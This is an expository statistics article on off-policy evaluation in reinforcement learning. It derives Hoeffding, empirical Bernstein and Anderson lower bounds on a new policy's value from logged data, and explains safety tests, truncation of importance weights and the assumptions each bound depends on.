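# Lower confidence bounds in off-policy evaluation and the Hoeffding penalty

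## What is estimated and what a lower bound promises

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records produced by one decision-making rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and the rewards that follow them. The methods are most useful where a trial run would be expensive or dangerous. A plain estimate is often not enough to act on in these settings, so decision-makers want a lower confidence bound. This is a figure that errs on the low side, with a stated limit on how often it exceeds the true value. The simplest kind takes an average over the records and subtracts a penalty.

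In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) gives the example of a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already have some method of choosing treatments, and there are records of past cases. An analyst uses the records to devise a different method. Before any patient is exposed to it, the clinic wants to know whether it would do worse than the current one.

Companies face the same problem with less at stake. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) studied a website with several hundred thousand visitors a day that must choose between two classes of advertisement whenever a visitor requests a page. They trained a simulator on the site's real data to check their answers. In the simulator, the present policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 steps, and a proposed policy earned about 0.086. A real company would have only the logs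 of the present policy. They used 2 million such logs to compute a 95% lower bound of 0.077 clicks per visitor for the proposed policy.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, or state. The *behaviour policy* collected the logged data. The *evaluation policy* is the new one, whose performance we want to estimate without running it. A *trajectory*, or record, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one logged episode, such as one patient's course of treatment or one visitor's history on a website. In a one-step problem, a trajectory is a single decision and its outcome.

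The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards discounted if the analyst wishes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

return = (total reward − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

The two limits come from the rules of the problem, not from the logs. Thomas uses a small test problem, the gridworld, in which an agent moves around a four-by-four board for at most 100 steps. The worst square takes away 10 points per step, so no total can fall below −1,000. No total can exceed 109. When these limits are rescaled to 0 and 1, a policy that wanders at random goes from an average of −72.4 points to a return of 0.836, and a much better policy goes from −2.2 points to 0.900. Loose limits make the rescaled returns closer together. Here a gap of 70 points becomes 0.064, and a bound must be tight to within that margin to tell the two policies apart.

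Off-policy evaluation estimates the expected return of the evaluation policy, written V below and also called its true value. V is the average return the policy would earn over an unlimited number of trajectories.

### The importance weight

Averaging the logged returns estimates the value of the behaviour policy, not the evaluation policy, because the behaviour policy determined how often each trajectory appeared. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to trajectories that the evaluation policy would have produced more often than the behaviour policy did. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) applied this older statistical technique to policy evaluation in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, aiming to learn about many policies from one stream of experience.

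Let h be a trajectory, and let P_e(h) and P_b(h) be its probabilities under the evaluation policy and the behaviour policy. Each of these is a long product. It starts with the probability of the first state. Every step then adds the policy's probability of choosing the logged action, and the environment's probability of answering with the logged reward and the next state. The environment's factors are the same whichever policy acts, so they cancel in the ratio, as does the factor for the first state:

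w(h) = P_e(h) / P_b(h) = [π_e(a₁|s₁) × … × π_e(a_T|s_T)] / [π_b(a₁|s₁) × … × π_b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is a policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and T is the number of steps. The ratio w(h) is the *importance weight*. The analyst needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, but not a model of how the disease progresses or what makes visitors click. Precup and colleagues point out that these probabilities may be unknown for complex decision-makers. For example, a clinic whose doctors decided by judgement has no record of them.

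The *weighted return* of record i, written X_i, is its return G(h) times its importance weight. Its expected value under the behaviour policy takes two lines, with sums over all trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce:

E[X] = Σ P_b(h) × [P_e(h) / P_b(h)] × G(h)

  = Σ P_e(h) × G(h) = V

Each weighted return is an unbiased estimate of V, and so is the average of n of them. The log can include data from several behaviour policies, as long as each record's weight uses the policy that produced it.

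The last equality requires that wherever the behaviour policy gives an action probability zero, the evaluation policy does too. Otherwise, the sum leaves out trajectories that the evaluation policy would sometimes produce. Because returns are never negative, leaving them out can lower the expected value below V but never raise it above V. Thomas and colleagues prove in an appendix that a lower bound stays valid in that case, though the missing trajectories make it looser.

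A one-step problem with two actions shows the arithmetic. The probabilities come from Precup and colleagues' simulations, and the returns are invented.

| Action | Probability under evaluation policy | Probability under behaviour policy | Importance weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.0000 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The true value of the evaluation policy is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. The behaviour policy has a value of 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30, and a plain average of its logged returns would converge to that value. The weighted returns average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.45, consistent with the proof.

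### Why the average alone is a poor basis for deployment

An unbiased estimate equals the true value on average over all the logs the company might have collected, but the company has only one log. With ten records in the example above, the estimate equals the true value of 0.45 only if exactly two records show action A, which happens about 30% of the time. If one record shows A, the estimate is 0.26, and if three do, it is 0.64. The estimate is 0.64 or more in roughly a third of ten-record logs.

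Longer trajectories make this far worse, because the weights multiply. Suppose the same choice comes up ten times in a row. The evaluation policy picks A every time in about 11% of its trajectories. The behaviour policy does so about once in ten million, and each such trajectory has a weight of 4¹⁰, a little over a million. A log of ordinary size contains no such trajectory, so its average leaves out about 11% of the evaluation policy's behaviour. If a log does happen to contain one, its average is far too high.

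Thomas's gridworld experiment shows the same pattern. He drew 500,000 trajectories from the policy that moves at random and used them to evaluate the better one. The average weighted return was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimals, but about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero and the largest was 68.3. Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of an underpowered car that has to climb out of a valley. Over 100,000 trajectories, the mean weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316. In a log of 1,000 records, that one trajectory would add 0.316 to the average, which is more than the mean of 0.191.

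Most small logs therefore give an estimate that is too low, and a few give one that is much too high. Overestimates are the errors that lead people to deploy a bad policy, and you can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is too high or too low.

### What delta promises

Probability theory provided a way to control that error. *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994; first published in 1963) derives upper limits on the probability that a sum of independent random variables exceeds its mean by a given amount. The limits depend only on the end points of each variable's range, so they hold for any distribution within that range. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on these inequalities until 1995.

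Thomas and colleagues combined this line of work with that of Precup and colleagues by treating each weighted return as one of the bounded quantities, and called the result high-confidence off-policy evaluation. Thomas's dissertation credits two earlier groups. In 2007, Mannor and colleagues analysed the error of estimates from a learned model of the environment. In 2013, Bottou and colleagues independently arrived at a similar use of importance sampling, with a guarantee that holds only approximately.

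Let L be the lower bound that a method computes from a dataset. The promise is

Pr(L ≤ V) ≥ 1 − delta

for a delta that the user fixes beforehand, commonly 0.05. Everything turns on which of these quantities is random. V is a fixed number, though an unknown one. The evaluation policy and the behaviour policy are fixed as well. L varies, because it depends on which trajectories happened to enter the log. If the company could collect its log afresh many times over, under the same behaviour policy, and compute L each time, then in the long run at most a fraction delta of those bounds would lie above V.

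Thomas reports that people often misunderstand what a confidence bound means, and gives the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance. The researcher computes 0.8. The researcher can correctly call 0.8 a 95% confidence lower bound, because the 95% describes the procedure that produced the number. It would be wrong to say that the policy's performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because once the data are in, 0.8 is either below the true value or above it, and nothing random remains. Saying "This policy is safe with probability 0.95" is the same mistake. To assign a probability to the policy itself, the researcher would need an assumption, made before seeing the data, about how common good policies are, and the bound does not rely on one.

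The guarantee has two further limits that matter in a clinic. V is an average over patients, so a high lower bound does not rule out terrible outcomes for some of them. The guarantee also holds only if the environment has not changed since the data were logged. Thomas gives the example of a bacterium that has since become resistant to a drug, where old records would make treatments with that drug look better than they now are.

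### Conservative bounds

The guarantee caps the error rate at delta, but the actual rate may be much lower, in which case statisticians call the bound conservative. The Hoeffding penalty is the largest possible weighted return times the square root of ln(1/delta)/(2n). In the two-action example, the largest weighted return is 2, so with n = 100 records and delta at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.245. For the bound to land above the true value of 0.45, the log would have to contain at least 33 choices of A where 20 are expected. The chance of that is about 0.16%, compared with the 5% the user agreed to accept.

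Thomas measured the same thing on a larger scale. He drew samples from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, much like that of weighted returns, and ran a million trials at sample sizes from 5 to 2,000. The two exact bounds he tested, both designed for quantities with no known upper limit, never exceeded the true mean.

A lower bound can have a low error rate because it is too loose to be useful. In Thomas's gridworld experiments, the Hoeffding bound never rose above zero. Every return is at least zero by construction, so such a bound is correct for any policy and cannot help anyone choose between policies.

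### The safety test

In the *safety test*, the user accepts the evaluation policy only if its lower bound reaches a required level, and otherwise keeps the present policy. The required level is usually the behaviour policy's return, but the user may set it higher or lower. Thomas calls a policy good if its true value reaches this level and bad otherwise.

A policy whose true value is below the required level can pass only if its lower bound exceeds its true value, which happens with probability at most delta. This reasoning applies when the candidate was chosen before anyone looked at the test data. Choosing among candidates using that data takes extra care.

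In the website example, the lower bound of 0.077 is just above the current policy's 0.0765, so the new policy passes the test. The true improvement was about 12%, but the bound supports a claim of less than 1%. In the two-action example, the evaluation policy is 50% better (0.45 against 0.30), but a typical log of 100 records gives a bound of about 0.205, so the test rejects it. The policy would pass with only about 13% of such logs. With around 270 records, a typical log is enough for it to pass.

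Rejection is therefore weak evidence about a policy, and acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems. Thomas illustrates this with a deliberately useless procedure that ignores the data, proposes nothing with probability 1 − delta, and otherwise proposes a random policy. It meets the guarantee because it rarely proposes anything. If no policy can reach the required level, every policy it proposes is bad. The safety test can have the same problem. If a team submits 1,000 policies that are all bad, each with a fresh log and delta at 0.05, it should expect up to 50 to pass.

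## Computing the Hoeffding bound from logged data

A clinic or company needs a value for the lower bound L to run the safety test, and the Hoeffding bound is the simplest way to compute one. The calculation uses the log, the action probabilities of both policies and a value of delta. Most of it is simple arithmetic, and the hard part is finding b, the largest weighted return that any record could have, whether or not such a record is in the log.

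### The procedure

1. Check the data. Each record needs its states, actions and rewards, and the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each action when it took it. Remove duplicates, and set aside any records that helped to design the evaluation policy. Drop incomplete records only if the reason for the gap has nothing to do with the outcome. Rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, using limits from the rules of the problem.

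2. Compute the weights. For each record, multiply the per-step probability ratios together to get the importance weight, then multiply the weight by the return to get X_i. The weights also allow another check on the data. Thomas proves that the expected weight is exactly 1 if the behaviour policy can take every action that the evaluation policy can. The average weight in a sound log should therefore be close to 1, if the log is large enough.

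3. Find b. Take the largest ratio of the two policies' probabilities over all states and actions, and raise it to the power of the number of steps. Skip actions that the behaviour policy never takes, because they cannot appear in a log. No return exceeds 1, so the result is a valid limit on the weighted return. If the behaviour policy gives each action it can take a probability of at least ε, then (1/ε)^T is a valid b for episodes of T steps.

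4. Average the X_i.

5. Subtract the penalty, b × √(ln(1/delta)/(2n)). If the result is negative, report zero, since V cannot be lower than that.

In step 3, a problem with many states may require a numerical search. Thomas used one, and notes that it only estimates the true maximum. In his experiments, a b that was too small could only make the older bounds he was competing with look better than they were. A team that wants to deploy a policy cannot risk a b that is too small, because the lower bound could then be too high. It is better off with a limit it can prove, such as (1/ε)^T.

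### A worked example

Suppose each episode has one decision, and the behaviour policy chooses among five actions with equal probability. No weight can exceed 1/0.2 = 5, so b is 5. The log holds 2,000 records, the weighted returns average 0.62, delta is 0.05, and the safety test requires 0.45.

penalty = 5 × √(ln 20 / 4,000) = 5 × √(2.996 / 4,000) = 5 × 0.0274 = 0.137

The lower bound is 0.62 − 0.137 = 0.483, so the policy passes. If the log had only 500 records with the same average, the penalty would be 0.274 and the bound 0.346, so the policy would fail.

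| Records (n) | b | delta | Penalty | Lower bound | Reaches 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.137 | 0.483 | Yes |
| 500 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.274 | 0.346 | No |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.170 | 0.4503 | Only just |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.208 | 0.412 | No |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.274 | 0.346 | No |

The penalty grows slowly as delta shrinks. Lowering delta from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the accepted error rate to a fifth and raises the penalty by only 24%. The range b has a larger effect, since doubling it doubles the penalty, as would discarding three quarters of the log.

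The penalty depends only on n, b and delta, not on the returns in the log. An analyst can therefore compute it before seeing any outcomes and tell whether a test has any chance of succeeding.

The formula also works in reverse. Thomas and colleagues wanted a method that could take a required level and return the confidence that the policy reaches it. For the Hoeffding bound, this means solving for delta:

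delta = exp(−2n × (average − required level)² / b²)

With 2,000 records, this gives 0.0098, or about 99% confidence that the policy reaches 0.45. With 500 records, it gives 0.31. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, but the user still has to fix the delta for the safety test beforehand, because choosing it afterwards so that the policy passes would invalidate the guarantee.

Some texts, including Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), use ln(2/delta) instead of the ln(1/delta) in the penalty above. This two-sided version limits both overestimates and underestimates. In the example, it would raise the penalty by 11%, to 0.152. A safety test can use the smaller penalty because it only needs protection against overestimates. The two-sided version suits the check on the average weight, which can be too high or too low. With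 2,000 records and weights between 0 and 5, the average weight should fall between about 0.85 and 1.15 in at least 95% of logs.

### Where the penalty comes from

To derive the lower confidence bound, we first find an upper bound on the probability that the average of the X_i exceeds V by t or more. We then choose t so that this upper bound equals delta.

The proof of the Hoeffding bound starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity U is never negative, then Pr(U ≥ u) ≤ E[U]/u for any positive u. This holds because the cases where U is at least u contribute at least u × Pr(U ≥ u) to the expected value, and the other cases cannot lower it.

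The next step is to apply this inequality to an exponential of the error. Let λ be any positive number, and write exp(x) for e to the power x. The average exceeds V by at least t exactly when the sum of the differences X_i − V is at least nt. That in turn happens exactly when exp(λ × sum) is at least exp(λnt). Markov's inequality then gives

Pr(average − V ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) × E[exp(λ × Σ(X_i − V))]

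The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the records are independent, the expected value of that product equals the product of the expected values:

Pr(average − V ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) × E[exp(λ(X₁ − V))] × … × E[exp(λ(X_n − V))]

Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor. If X always lies between 0 and b and has expected value V, then

E[exp(λ(X − V))] ≤ exp(λ²b²/8)

We can prove this by treating the logarithm of the left side as a function of λ. At λ = 0, the function and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is the variance X would have if we multiplied each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λX). X would still lie between 0 and b, never more than b/2 from the midpoint, so this variance is at most b²/4. Given the zero value and slope at λ = 0, this limit on the second derivative means the function is at most λ²b²/8.

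Putting the pieces together gives

Pr(average − V ≥ t) ≤ exp(nλ²b²/8 − λnt)

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest, which is λ = 4t/b². The result is Hoeffding's inequality for an average:

Pr(average − V ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/b²)

Setting the right side equal to delta and solving for t gives t = b × √(ln(1/delta)/(2n)), which is the penalty.

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states the result for sums in which each variable has its own range, so the sum of the squared ranges replaces nb². Thomas uses this version, which allows one log to combine records from several behaviour policies.

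The penalty contains b because the derivation uses nothing about the spread of the X_i except their range. The logarithm comes from the exponential, and it makes the penalty grow slowly as delta shrinks. If we apply Markov's inequality to the square of the error instead, the penalty becomes b/(2√(n × delta)), which is 0.25 in the worked example, compared with 0.137 for the Hoeffding penalty. Lowering delta to 0.01 would then raise the penalty to 0.56, an increase of 124% instead of 24%.

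The Hoeffding bound is loose when b is large. Its derivation allows for a variance of b²/4, which occurs only if X is 0 half the time and b the other half, making V equal to b/2. But V is at most 1, so the variance cannot be that large when b is greater than 2. Since X² is never more than bX, the variance of X is at most V(b − V). If V is 0.62 and b is 5, this limit is 2.7, compared with 6.25 from Hoeffding's lemma. If b is a million, the variance is below a million, compared with the lemma's 250 billion. The Hoeffding penalty therefore overstates the uncertainty more and more as b grows, so bounds that measure the variance from the data can be tighter.

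### Why long episodes defeat the bound

In an episode with several steps, b is the largest per-step ratio raised to the number of steps. A per-step ratio of 2 is not unusual, since it arises whenever the evaluation policy takes an action with probability 0.8 and the behaviour policy takes it with probability 0.4. The table shows how many trajectories are needed to reduce the penalty to 0.1 when delta is 0.05.

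| Steps | b | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | About 600 |
| 5 | 32 | About 153,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 157 million |
| 20 | About 1.05 million | About 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Each extra step doubles b and quadruples the number of trajectories needed. A website with half a million visitors a day would need about 900,000 years to collect the log in the last row.

Experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. The website simulation of Thomas and colleagues also had 20 steps per visitor, and the Hoeffding bound never rose above −22 clicks per visitor with up to 20 million trajectories. A per-step ratio of just under 3 over 20 steps made b larger than a billion for their underpowered car.

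Thomas's gridworld is the extreme case. The behaviour policy moves in each of four directions with probability 0.25, so the ratio can be almost 4 at each of up to 100 steps. He computed b = 8.9 × 10⁵⁹. The quantity being estimated cannot exceed 1, but with his 500,000 trajectories the penalty is about 1.5 × 10⁵⁷.

Knowledge of the problem can sometimes justify a smaller b, for example if the largest ratio can occur at only a few steps. Thomas doubts that this would help much in the gridworld. He imagines an evaluation policy that walks to a rewarding square and then chooses "down" until time runs out. The random policy could produce the same trajectory by chance, with a return close to 1 and a weight of around 4⁹⁶, or 6 × 10⁵⁷. A huge b can therefore accurately reflect what the log might contain, even if such a trajectory is too unlikely ever to appear in it.

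Using a different bound would not fully solve the problem, because the variance of importance sampling itself easily grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Jiang and Li point out. They describe strict confidence intervals as "usually too pessimistic" in practice, and in their experiments they use intervals based on the normal distribution, which are narrower but hold only approximately.

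The Hoeffding bound works best when episodes are short or the new policy stays close to the old one. If the largest ratio is 1.1, then b is 6.7 after 20 steps, and about 6,800 trajectories bring the penalty down to 0.1. With the same largest ratio, b is almost 14,000 after 100 steps, and the same penalty needs about 28 billion trajectories.

The growth comes entirely from the weights, so it disappears if the analyst can safely collect data from the new policy itself. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do this for language models. They treat each response to a prompt as a single step, and a second model scores how harmful the response is. The candidate model writes the responses, so they need no importance weights. Their main test assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, but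 they offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for any distribution with known limits. Generating text in a laboratory harms nobody, but a clinic cannot test a treatment policy on patients without risking harm.

### What the bound assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails

The guarantee that the error rate is at most delta depends on several conditions. Violating some of them only makes the bound too low, so a good policy may fail the test, but violating others makes it too high, so a bad policy can pass.

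The value of b must be an upper limit on the weighted return of every record that the behaviour policy could produce. The largest weighted return in the log does not meet this requirement, because it changes from one log to the next and Hoeffding's lemma requires a limit that does not depend on the sample. In the gridworld experiment the largest weighted return was 68.3, and using it as b would give a lower bound of about 0.78 instead of −1.5 × 10⁵⁷. Although 0.78 happens to lie below the true value of 0.900, the derivation does not justify calling it a 95% lower bound. An analyst who wants a smaller range can truncate the weighted returns at a threshold chosen without looking at the same records.

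A more common mistake is to set b to 1 because the returns lie between 0 and 1, even though the weights widen that range. Suppose that in the worked example the weighted return is 5 in 12.4% of records and 0 in the rest, so that V is 0.62. Setting b to 1 reduces the penalty to 0.027, and the bound then exceeds the true value in nearly a quarter of logs, although the user accepted a failure rate of only 5%.

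The logged action probabilities must be correct. If the behaviour policy takes an action with probability 0.20 but the log gives 0.18, every weight for that action is 11% too high. If the error occurs at each step of a 20-step episode, the weight is about eight times its correct value. More data makes this worse, because the penalty shrinks while the average converges to the wrong value. The check on the average weight catches large errors but can miss small ones. In the worked example, an 11% error would raise the average weight to at most 1.11, which chance alone could produce with 2,000 records. If the logged probability is too high, the weights are too small and the bound is too cautious.

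Records must be independent of each other, but the steps within one trajectory can be dependent because the derivation treats the whole trajectory as one X_i. Independence fails when several records share a cause. Suppose the 2,000 records in the example come from 500 patients, each logged four times with the same result. The log then contains only 500 independent observations, and the correct bound is 0.346 instead of 0.483. An analyst who misses this approves a policy that should have failed. With a penalty of 0.137 and 500 independent records, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the error rate is at most 47%.

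The bound still holds under some kinds of dependence between records. Hoeffding extended his inequality to samples drawn without replacement from a finite population. The bound also holds if the company adjusted its behaviour policy during logging in response to earlier records, provided the same limit b applies throughout and each weight uses the probabilities in force when its record was logged. Each X_i then still has expected value V given everything that came before, so the derivation can proceed one record at a time.

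The evaluation policy must not depend on the records used to test it. Jiang and Li note that in practice people often compute the new policy from logged data, and that importance sampling is then unbiased only on separate data. As an extreme case, suppose that half of the 2,000 records have a return of 1 and the rest have 0, and that each logged situation is unique, as a patient's full history would be. A policy is then built to repeat the logged action wherever it succeeded and pick a different one wherever it failed. Each success gets a weight of 5 and each failure a weight of 0, so the weighted returns average 2.5. The lower bound is 2.36, although the policy's true average return cannot exceed 1. The policy is fitted to the logged patients and may do no better than chance on new ones.

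The usual remedy is to split the data. Chittepu and colleagues train their candidate model on one part of the dataset and keep the rest for the safety test. If the candidate fails, their algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the user can go back to the previous model. Splitting makes the penalty larger, because n includes only the records set aside for the test.

The environment must stay the same between logging and deployment, unlike in the resistant bacterium example. For language models, Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare during training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Suppose a policy's true value was 0.50 during logging and has since fallen to 0.40. A lower bound of 0.483 was correct for the old environment, but the policy now falls short of the required 0.45. No calculation on the old log can detect this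 drop. Thomas argues that some such assumption is unavoidable, since past data can guide future decisions only if the future resembles the past.

The last condition is support: the behaviour policy should be able to take every action that the evaluation policy might take. Unlike the others, this one can fail without making the lower bound invalid. The proof by Thomas and colleagues starts from the fact that a log can only contain trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce. The expected weighted return is therefore

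E[X] = Σ P_e(h) × G(h), over trajectories the behaviour policy can produce

  = V − Σ P_e(h) × G(h), over trajectories that only the evaluation policy can produce

  ≤ V

The second line holds because trajectories that the evaluation policy never produces have P_e(h) = 0 and add nothing to either sum. The last line holds because probabilities and rescaled returns are nonnegative, so the amount subtracted is too. The Hoeffding bound is at most E[X] with probability at least 1 − delta. Since E[X] is at most V, the bound is also at most V with at least that probability.

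Missing support still lowers the estimate. Suppose that in 30% of episodes the evaluation policy takes an action the behaviour policy never tries, and earns an average return of 0.8 in them. The estimate then averages 0.24 below V, and more data from the same behaviour policy will not close the gap. The average weight helps to diagnose this because it settles near 0.7 instead of 1. In long episodes, a low average weight can also mean that the log is too small to contain the rare trajectories with very large weights.

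The argument requires returns that are never negative. If an analyst used raw rewards and the untried action tended to lose 10 points, leaving it out would push the estimate above V. Rescaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1 prevents this.

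## Truncating large weights and using the sample variance

The Hoeffding penalty is based on the largest spread possible within a range of b, even when the logged values cluster closely. An analyst can often get a smaller penalty by measuring the spread of the logged values, or by capping the few weighted returns that make the range so large. With either method, the bound still exceeds the true value with probability at most delta, for any number of records.

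### The empirical Bernstein bound

If the analyst knew the true variance of the weighted returns, σ², an older result called Bennett's inequality would give the penalty

√(2σ² ln(1/delta)/n) + b ln(1/delta)/(3n)

This formula divides the range by n, whereas the Hoeffding penalty divides it by √n. With a hundred times as many records, the range's contribution falls to a hundredth of its size instead of a tenth.

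In practice nobody knows σ². Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance s², which is the sum of the squared differences between the X_i and their average, divided by n − 1. Their lower bound is

L = average − √(2s² ln(2/delta)/n) − 7b ln(2/delta)/(3(n − 1))

The sample variance can be too small by chance, so the proof has to limit that error too. Maurer and Pontil show that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the true standard deviation is at most s + b√(2 ln(1/delta)/(n − 1)). They spend half of delta on this limit and the other half on Bennett's inequality, which turns both logarithms into k = ln(2/delta). Putting the limit into Bennett's penalty gives

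√(2s²k/n) + 2bk/√(n(n − 1)) + bk/(3n)

If we replace n with the slightly smaller n − 1 in both denominators, the last two terms add up to 7bk/(3(n − 1)). Six sevenths of this range term comes from having to estimate the variance.

The table uses b = 5 and delta = 0.05, as in the worked example, and a sample variance of 1.2.

| Records (n) | Hoeffding penalty | Variance term | Range term | Empirical Bernstein penalty |
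|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| 200 | 0.433 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.427 |
| 500 | 0.274 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.219 |
| 2,000 | 0.137 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| 20,000 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

With 2,000 records, the lower bound is 0.532, compared with 0.483 under Hoeffding. If the average stayed at 0.62, the bound would reach the required 0.45 with about 725 records, compared with about 1,300 under Hoeffding. Below about 190 records, the Hoeffding penalty is smaller because the range term in the sample-variance penalty is still large. The analyst should choose between the two bounds before seeing the returns. If the analyst computed both and kept the higher one, an error in either could make the result wrong, so each bound would have to use delta/2.

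The gain is much larger in long episodes. In the earlier 20-step example with a per-step ratio of 2, a busy website would need about 900,000 years of logs to reduce the Hoeffding penalty to 0.1. The range term of the empirical Bernstein penalty falls to 0.1 with about 90 million trajectories, which the same website could collect in six months, although the variance term adds to the total penalty.

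The records must be independent but need not share one distribution, so a log can still combine data from several behaviour policies. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, describes the overall increase in the penalty from estimating the variance as relatively small. In the example, a known variance of 1.2 would reduce the penalty at 2,000 records from 0.088 to 0.062.

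Statisticians have since found tighter versions. In *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) point out that the main term of the 2009 bound stays larger than that of the bound for a known variance, however large the log, because the 2009 bound splits delta evenly. At delta = 0.05, using ln(2/delta) instead of ln(1/delta) makes the main term 11% too large. A more careful split removes this excess. They also report that newer empirical Bernstein bounds are considerably tighter in practice. One of these measures each record's distance from a prediction based on the earlier records, so it needs no separate limit on the variance. All of these bounds still assume a known range, and a range in the billions would still dominate them.

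### Anderson's bound

A lower bound doesn't have to depend on b. Weighted returns are never negative, so if a log is missing some rare, very large ones, its average is too low, which is an acceptable error when the analyst wants only a lower bound.

Anderson published a bound in 1969 that works this way. It starts from the distribution function, which gives, for each value x, the probability that a weighted return is at most x. The log supplies an estimate of this function, namely the share of records at or below x. An inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1956, and that Massart sharpened in 1990, limits the error of that estimate at every x simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − delta, the true function is nowhere more than

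ε = √(ln(2/delta)/(2n))

above the estimate. The analyst raises the whole estimated function by ε, caps it at 1, and computes the mean of the resulting distribution. Thomas and colleagues write the result with the records sorted from smallest to largest as z₁, …, z_n, and with z₀ = 0:

L = z_n − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) × min(1, i/n + ε), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

The formula uses the largest record in the log, z_n, where other bounds use b. Raising the distribution function by ε moves a share ε of the probability from the top of the distribution to zero, so the bound is the ordinary average with the largest ε × n records counted as zeros.

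In the worked example with 2,000 records, ε is about 0.030, so Anderson's bound replaces the 61 largest values with zeros. If all of them were at the maximum of 5, the penalty would be 0.152, slightly larger than Hoeffding's 0.137. Anderson's bound does better when the largest logged values are far below b. According to Thomas and colleagues, it tends to be looser than the empirical Bernstein bound when the distribution has no long tail.

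It also requires all records to come from the same distribution, because it uses them to estimate a single distribution function. Weighted returns from two behaviour policies can have the same mean but very different distributions, so an analyst cannot pool them.

### Truncating the weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that does not depend on b, like Anderson's, but is as tight as the empirical Bernstein bound and can handle several behaviour policies. They achieve this in Theorem 1 by truncation. For a single threshold c, the argument has four steps.

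1. Fix a positive threshold c without looking at the records that will enter the bound.

2. Replace every X_i with Y_i = min(X_i, c). A weighted return of 40 stays at 40 if c is 100, and a weighted return of 316 becomes 100.

3. Apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the Y_i. They always lie between 0 and c, so c takes the place of b:

   L = average of Y_i − √(2s_Y² ln(2/delta)/n) − 7c ln(2/delta)/(3(n − 1))

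   Here s_Y² is the sample variance of the Y_i.

4. Use L as a lower bound for V. Y_i is never larger than X_i, so its expected value is at most E[X_i], which is at most V. Any number below the expected value of Y_i is therefore also below V.

Truncation would fail for an upper bound, because the part cut off could be arbitrarily large. The theorem requires only that E[X_i] be at most V, so it also applies to logs in which the behaviour policy never takes some of the evaluation policy's actions.

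The general theorem allows a different threshold c_i for each record, which helps when one behaviour policy produces much larger weights than another. The proof divides each Y_i by its own c_i, so that every value lies between 0 and 1, and applies Maurer and Pontil's inequality. It then multiplies the result by n/Σ(1/c_i) to return to the original scale. Computing the bound takes a single pass through the log. This theorem gave the lower bound of 0.077 clicks for the website's new advertising policy.

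### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold c makes the penalty large, as a large b does. With 100,000 trajectories and delta at 0.05, the range term is about 0.009 for c = 100, 0.086 for c = 1,000 and 0.86 for c = 10,000. A low threshold keeps the penalty small but removes part of the average. The best threshold depends on how much of the average comes from very large weighted returns.

With truncation, the bound can also give a policy almost no credit for much of what it does. When the two-action choice is repeated ten times in a row, the evaluation policy picks A every time in 11% of its trajectories, and each of these has a weight of about a million. With c = 100, they add at most about 0.00001 to the expected value of Y_i, however good their outcomes are.

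Choosing the threshold c that gives the highest bound on the same records would break the guarantee. For each fixed threshold, the bound is too high in at most a fraction delta of logs, but those logs differ between thresholds, so the highest bound can be too high in more than a fraction delta of logs. An analyst could preserve the guarantee by testing 20 thresholds at delta/20 each, but at delta = 0.05 this would raise the variance term by 35% and the range term by 81%.

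Thomas and colleagues split the data instead. They use one twentieth of the records to choose c and the other nineteen twentieths to compute the bound. Losing 5% of the records raises the variance term by less than 3%. For each candidate c, they take the average and sample variance of the truncated returns in the small part, and use them to predict the bound that the large part would give:

predicted bound = average − √(2s_Y² ln(2/delta)/n_large) − 7c ln(2/delta)/(3(n_large − 1))

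Here n_large is the number of records in the large part. Among values of c that are at least 1, they choose the one with the highest prediction. If the log comes from several behaviour policies, they split each policy's records in the same proportion.

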